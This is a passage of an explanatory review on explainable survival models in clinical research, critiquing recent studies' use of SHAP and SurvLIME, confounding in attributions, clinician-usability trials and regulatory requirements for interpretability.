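Siddiqui, Al-Musa and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Survival Modeling in Pediatric Hematopoietic Stem Cell Transplantation*, studied 839 children in Riyadh, of whom 236 died. To keep the models from using information that a doctor wouldn't yet have, they fitted one set for the day of the transplant and another for the 721 children who were still alive and under observation after 100 days. The second set also used two early complications as predictors.

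The abstract reports C-indexes of 0.870 and 0.840 for two random survival forests at day 100, compared with 0.721 for the Cox model. However, the results table gives the forests 0.722 and 0.719. These are out-of-bag scores, so each child's prediction comes only from trees grown without that child. By this fairer measure, the forests ranked children no better than the Cox model. Their integrated Brier scores were lower (0.097 and 0.102 against 0.125), but the paper doesn't say whether these are also out-of-bag.

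The child's diagnosis had the highest permutation importance in both forests, followed by the source of the stem cells. A liver complication called sinusoidal obstruction syndrome ranked last of six covariates in one forest and fifth in the other. But it lowered predicted survival more than any other factor did for patient 11, a child with an inherited blood disorder. These findings are compatible because only 12 percent of the children had the complication.

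Siddiqui and colleagues warn repeatedly that these contributions describe the model and are not causal effects. They also note that the favourable prediction is consistent with the child having survived for more than ten years, but one case is weak evidence for the model or its explanation.

### Choosing genes for a Cox model

An explanation did change the final model in *Harnessing cutting-edge techniques to identify novel gene expression signatures* (Blanda, Manitto and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had gene-activity data from 457 patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, 290 of whom died. They narrowed 20,867 genes to 685 and then compared several ways of choosing among them.

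They sorted the methods into two groups. The "transparency" group contained the lasso and Bayesian model averaging, which combines many simple models and keeps the genes that the most probable ones include. The "explainability" group contained a random survival forest, explained with importance scores, and a Cox-Time network, explained with SHAP and LIME. They then fitted an ordinary Cox model to each resulting list of genes and tested it on 136 patients set aside for this purpose.

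| How the genes were chosen | Genes | C-index (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 3 | 0.585 (0.522–0.648) |
| Bayesian model averaging | 9 | 0.541 (0.474–0.607) |
| Forest importance | 10 | 0.562 (0.497–0.627) |
| SHAP on the network | 10 | 0.639 (0.581–0.696) |
| LIME on the network | 10 | 0.559 (0.496–0.622) |
| In both the SHAP and LIME lists | 5 | 0.561 (0.495–0.628) |

Blanda and colleagues used explanations of a network to build a Cox model, which reverses the 2020 proposal of explaining a network with a Cox model. All six rows of the table describe Cox models, so it doesn't show how well the network itself predicts.

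The SHAP list did best, but its interval overlaps with the lasso's, and the best of six results on the same 136 patients is probably partly luck. The researchers suggest that SHAP succeeded by uncovering nonlinear patterns, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the final model is a weighted sum and can't use them. SHAP and LIME agreed on only five of their ten genes, although they were explaining the same network. Most of the genes in the SHAP list have no established link to this leukaemia, and the researchers say the list needs testing in other patients.

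*Explainable AI for Predicting Mortality Risk in Metastatic Cancer* describes a similar procedure for building Cox models from the features that SHAP ranked highest in a boosted-tree classifier.

### A network that supported a simpler score

Watanabe, Tomoda and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Deep Learning Model for Predicting Overall Survival*, trained DeepSurv on data from 472 Japanese patients who received radiotherapy to relieve symptoms of cancer in their bones. In repeated cross-validation with the same 14 covariates, DeepSurv had a C-index of 0.779 (95 percent interval 0.751 to 0.807) and the Cox model had one of 0.763 (0.737 to 0.789). SHAP and SurvLIME both ranked performance status, a rating of how well patients manage daily life, as the most important covariate by far.

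The researchers concluded that the covariates' effects are mostly additive, so a simple bedside score would work as well as a network. The explanation helped them decide which kind of model to use, but most of the evidence came from the accuracy comparison. A ranking of separate contributions can't rule out interactions. None of these studies reports that an explanation changed a patient's treatment.

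The two explanation methods agreed less well than the paper suggests. The paper names male sex as the second most important factor for both, but sex isn't among the five largest SurvLIME coefficients it lists. SurvLIME's coefficients were also much smaller than those of the Cox model fitted to the same standardised covariates (0.47 against 0.79 for performance status, and −0.17 against −0.34 for radiation dose). The network may have learned weaker effects, or SurvLIME may have understated their size, as it did in earlier tests on known Cox models. Running SurvLIME on the Cox model as well would have helped distinguish these possibilities.

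### Which uses the methods support

Researchers use these explanations to check a model against medical knowledge, choose covariates, explain one patient's risk and propose causes.

Explanations can help to check a model. If a forest predicts that patients live longer because of an administrative code, an attribution plot can reveal the mistake. Doctors' agreement with an explanation is weaker evidence that the model is sound. For *Survival Meets Classification*, a panel of physicians reviewed the most important features in survival forests for five chronic diseases and "largely agreed" with them. But a panel of three physicians had also helped to choose the candidate features as known risk factors, which made agreement likely. *Explainable AI in Healthcare* notes that a medically plausible explanation may still be wrong about how the model works. One test is to change the features ranked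 as important and see whether the prediction changes as expected.

An explanation can supply a shortlist of covariates for a new model even if it describes the black box badly, as long as researchers then test the new model on other patients. Blanda and colleagues did this, although a fairer test would use patients whose data weren't used to pick the best shortlist.

SurvSHAP(t) is suitable for explaining one patient's risk if the reader knows which reference patients it used and how it treats correlated covariates. SurvLIME needs the checks described in the section on its failures before anyone relies on it for an individual patient. The case of Patient 204 shows how a plot can appear to give a doctor reasons that are backwards.

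Researchers may use an explanation of a survival model to form hypotheses about causes, but the explanation can't show that changing a covariate would change a patient's survival. Testing that requires a randomized trial or another study designed to estimate causal effects.

### Why an attribution is not a treatment effect

In Watanabe and colleagues' data, patients with a higher planned radiation dose lived longer (hazard ratio 0.71 per standard deviation of dose), and both SHAP and SurvLIME linked higher doses to lower predicted mortality. But doctors tend to give longer courses of radiotherapy to patients they expect to live longer. This can make a higher dose look beneficial even if it has no effect on survival, as a hypothetical example shows.

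| | Patients given high dose | Patients given low dose | One-year survival with either dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit patients | 80 | 20 | 60% |
| Frail patients | 20 | 80 | 20% |

Among the 100 patients on the high dose, 48 fit and 4 frail patients survive the year, or 52 percent. On the low dose, 12 fit and 16 frail patients survive, or 28 percent. A model given each patient's dose but not their frailty will correctly predict 52 and 28 percent. The average prediction is 40 percent, so the Shapley value of a high dose is +12 percentage points. This value describes the model accurately, but survival would stay at 40 percent if doctors gave everyone the high dose.

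If the data included frailty, an accurate model would not use the dose, and only conditional Shapley values would still assign the dose a nonzero contribution.

Watanabe and colleagues adjusted for performance status and the spread of the cancer, and the association between dose and survival remained. They rightly don't treat this as evidence that a higher dose prolongs life. Doctors may also have considered blood results or planned drug treatment when choosing the dose, and the data included neither.

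A directly readable model doesn't prevent this mistake. *Explainable machine learning model of coronary artery disease combined with diabetes* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 389 patients and based its main model on Cox regression. The model had a C-index of 0.74 in the validation group, and a random survival forest did about as well or slightly better. Patients on diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid, had a hazard ratio of 1.75 for death. The researchers thought this was probably because these patients were sicker, but they also said the findings showed a need for "judicious prescription".

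That advice may be sensible, and they also cite earlier research on diuretics, but their hazard ratio can't support it. The ratio doesn't separate the effect of the drug from the effect of the illness that led doctors to prescribe it. Patients also counted as users only after taking the drug for six months, so nobody who died earlier could be one. This bias favours diuretics and makes the hazard ratio even harder to interpret.

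### Tests with clinicians

Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues (2026) ran the most relevant test in *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*. They had 20 physicians, half of them lung cancer specialists, each assess ten patients with advanced lung cancer who were on immunotherapy. The physicians first used only the patient's data, then saw a model's survival predictions with SHAP plots and could revise their answers. The survival model was a Cox model because survival forests and boosted trees had done no better.

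| Physicians' estimates | Without the model | With predictions and SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Correct survival range, out of five | 16.5% | 22.5% |
| Correct on whether treatment would control the disease | 57% | 65% |
| Share of patients with disease control whom physicians identified | 72% | 87% |

The reported 36 percent improvement in survival estimates was an increase from 33 correct answers out of 200 (16.5 percent) to 45 (22.5 percent). Choosing one of the five ranges at random would be right 20 percent of the time. When the model was wrong about disease control, specialists followed its advice in 72 percent of cases and other physicians in 64 percent.

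No group of physicians saw the predictions without the SHAP plots, so the study can't show whether the explanations helped. Each physician also considered every patient twice, which could have improved the second answer even without a model.

A prediction can change doctors' estimates of prognosis even when it comes without an explanation. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) showed 51 oncologists descriptions of three invented lung cancer patients, then added a forecast from a hypothetical black-box algorithm. An estimate counted as accurate if it was within 33 percent of a benchmark based on a published prognostic index. Before the oncologists saw the forecast, 54.9 percent of their estimates were accurate, and this share rose by 20.9 percentage points afterward (95 percent interval 13.9 to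 27.9).

A forecast in months raised doctors' accuracy by 27.4 points, but telling doctors only how the patient compared with their other patients raised it by 2.0. The researchers had centred the forecasts in months on the same benchmark that defined accuracy, so doctors could score well by copying them. The forecasts hardly changed how often doctors recommended palliative care or a discussion of future care.

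To separate the effect of explanations from the effect of predictions, a study has to add them one at a time. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* describes such a study, in which clinicians estimated the age of a pregnancy. Adding explanations to the predictions did not significantly change the clinicians' reliance on the model or their reported trust in it. This wasn't a survival task, but it shows why Prelaj and colleagues' results can't be credited to SHAP.

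Explanations may also fail to expose a faulty model. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they were shown a deliberately biased model's predictions and explanations, and the explanations did not help them notice the bias. The explanations may not have caused the fall, since biased predictions can mislead people on their own. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) cites other experiments in which explanations made people more accurate or less inclined to follow a model blindly. The effect of explanations probably depends on the task and on whether they help users spot errors.

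Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, showed 39 nurses and physicians three kinds of explanation for predictions that five hospital patients would deteriorate. All three increased trust in the model, and attributions, which score each feature's contribution, increased it most. But the study did not measure whether clinicians made better judgements, so it doesn't show which explanation is most useful. An expert also considered all five patients high-risk, so more trust was harmless here, but it could be dangerous when a model is wrong.

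### How often studies check their explanations

No review seems to have counted how often clinical survival studies report the fidelity or stability of their explanations. The closest count is in *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, which reviewed 169 studies that used AI for kidney disease and found that only 16 reported any explanation method or interpretable model. The review adds that using SHAP or LIME does not show that an explanation is stable or clinically useful.

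None of the first four studies in this section gives a numerical measure of fidelity. Siddiqui and colleagues did compare explanations across two forests and several methods, a partial check on stability. In surgery, *Explainable Machine Learning Predictive Models for Surgical Site Infections* found that many studies report "feature importance" without making clear whether it concerns one patient's prediction or the model's overall accuracy.

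*Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* states that researchers have no agreed standard. It suggests repeatedly making small changes to a patient's data and reporting how well the feature rankings agree. A survival study could do this for predictions at one year and five years and report the results alongside the C-index and Brier score.

### What regulators ask for

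Murris (2025), in *Tree-Based Approaches for Interpretable Modeling in Healthcare*, says that the poor interpretability of random survival forests makes regulatory compliance harder. Shi and colleagues go further, writing that European data protection law requires machine-learning models in public health to be explainable. The General Data Protection Regulation is narrower, entitling people to meaningful information about the logic of certain fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. This right will often not apply when a doctor treats a predicted survival curve as one consideration among several.

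The EU's AI Act goes further for high-risk systems, which can include medical software that needs an outside safety assessment. Developers must make these systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and must allow for human oversight. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system.

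In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. A short Cox score can meet this condition more easily than a forest with a thousand trees.

None of these three laws requires an inherently interpretable model, so a hospital may use a black box if it meets the other requirements. The laws also don't prescribe SHAP, SurvLIME or any other explanation method.
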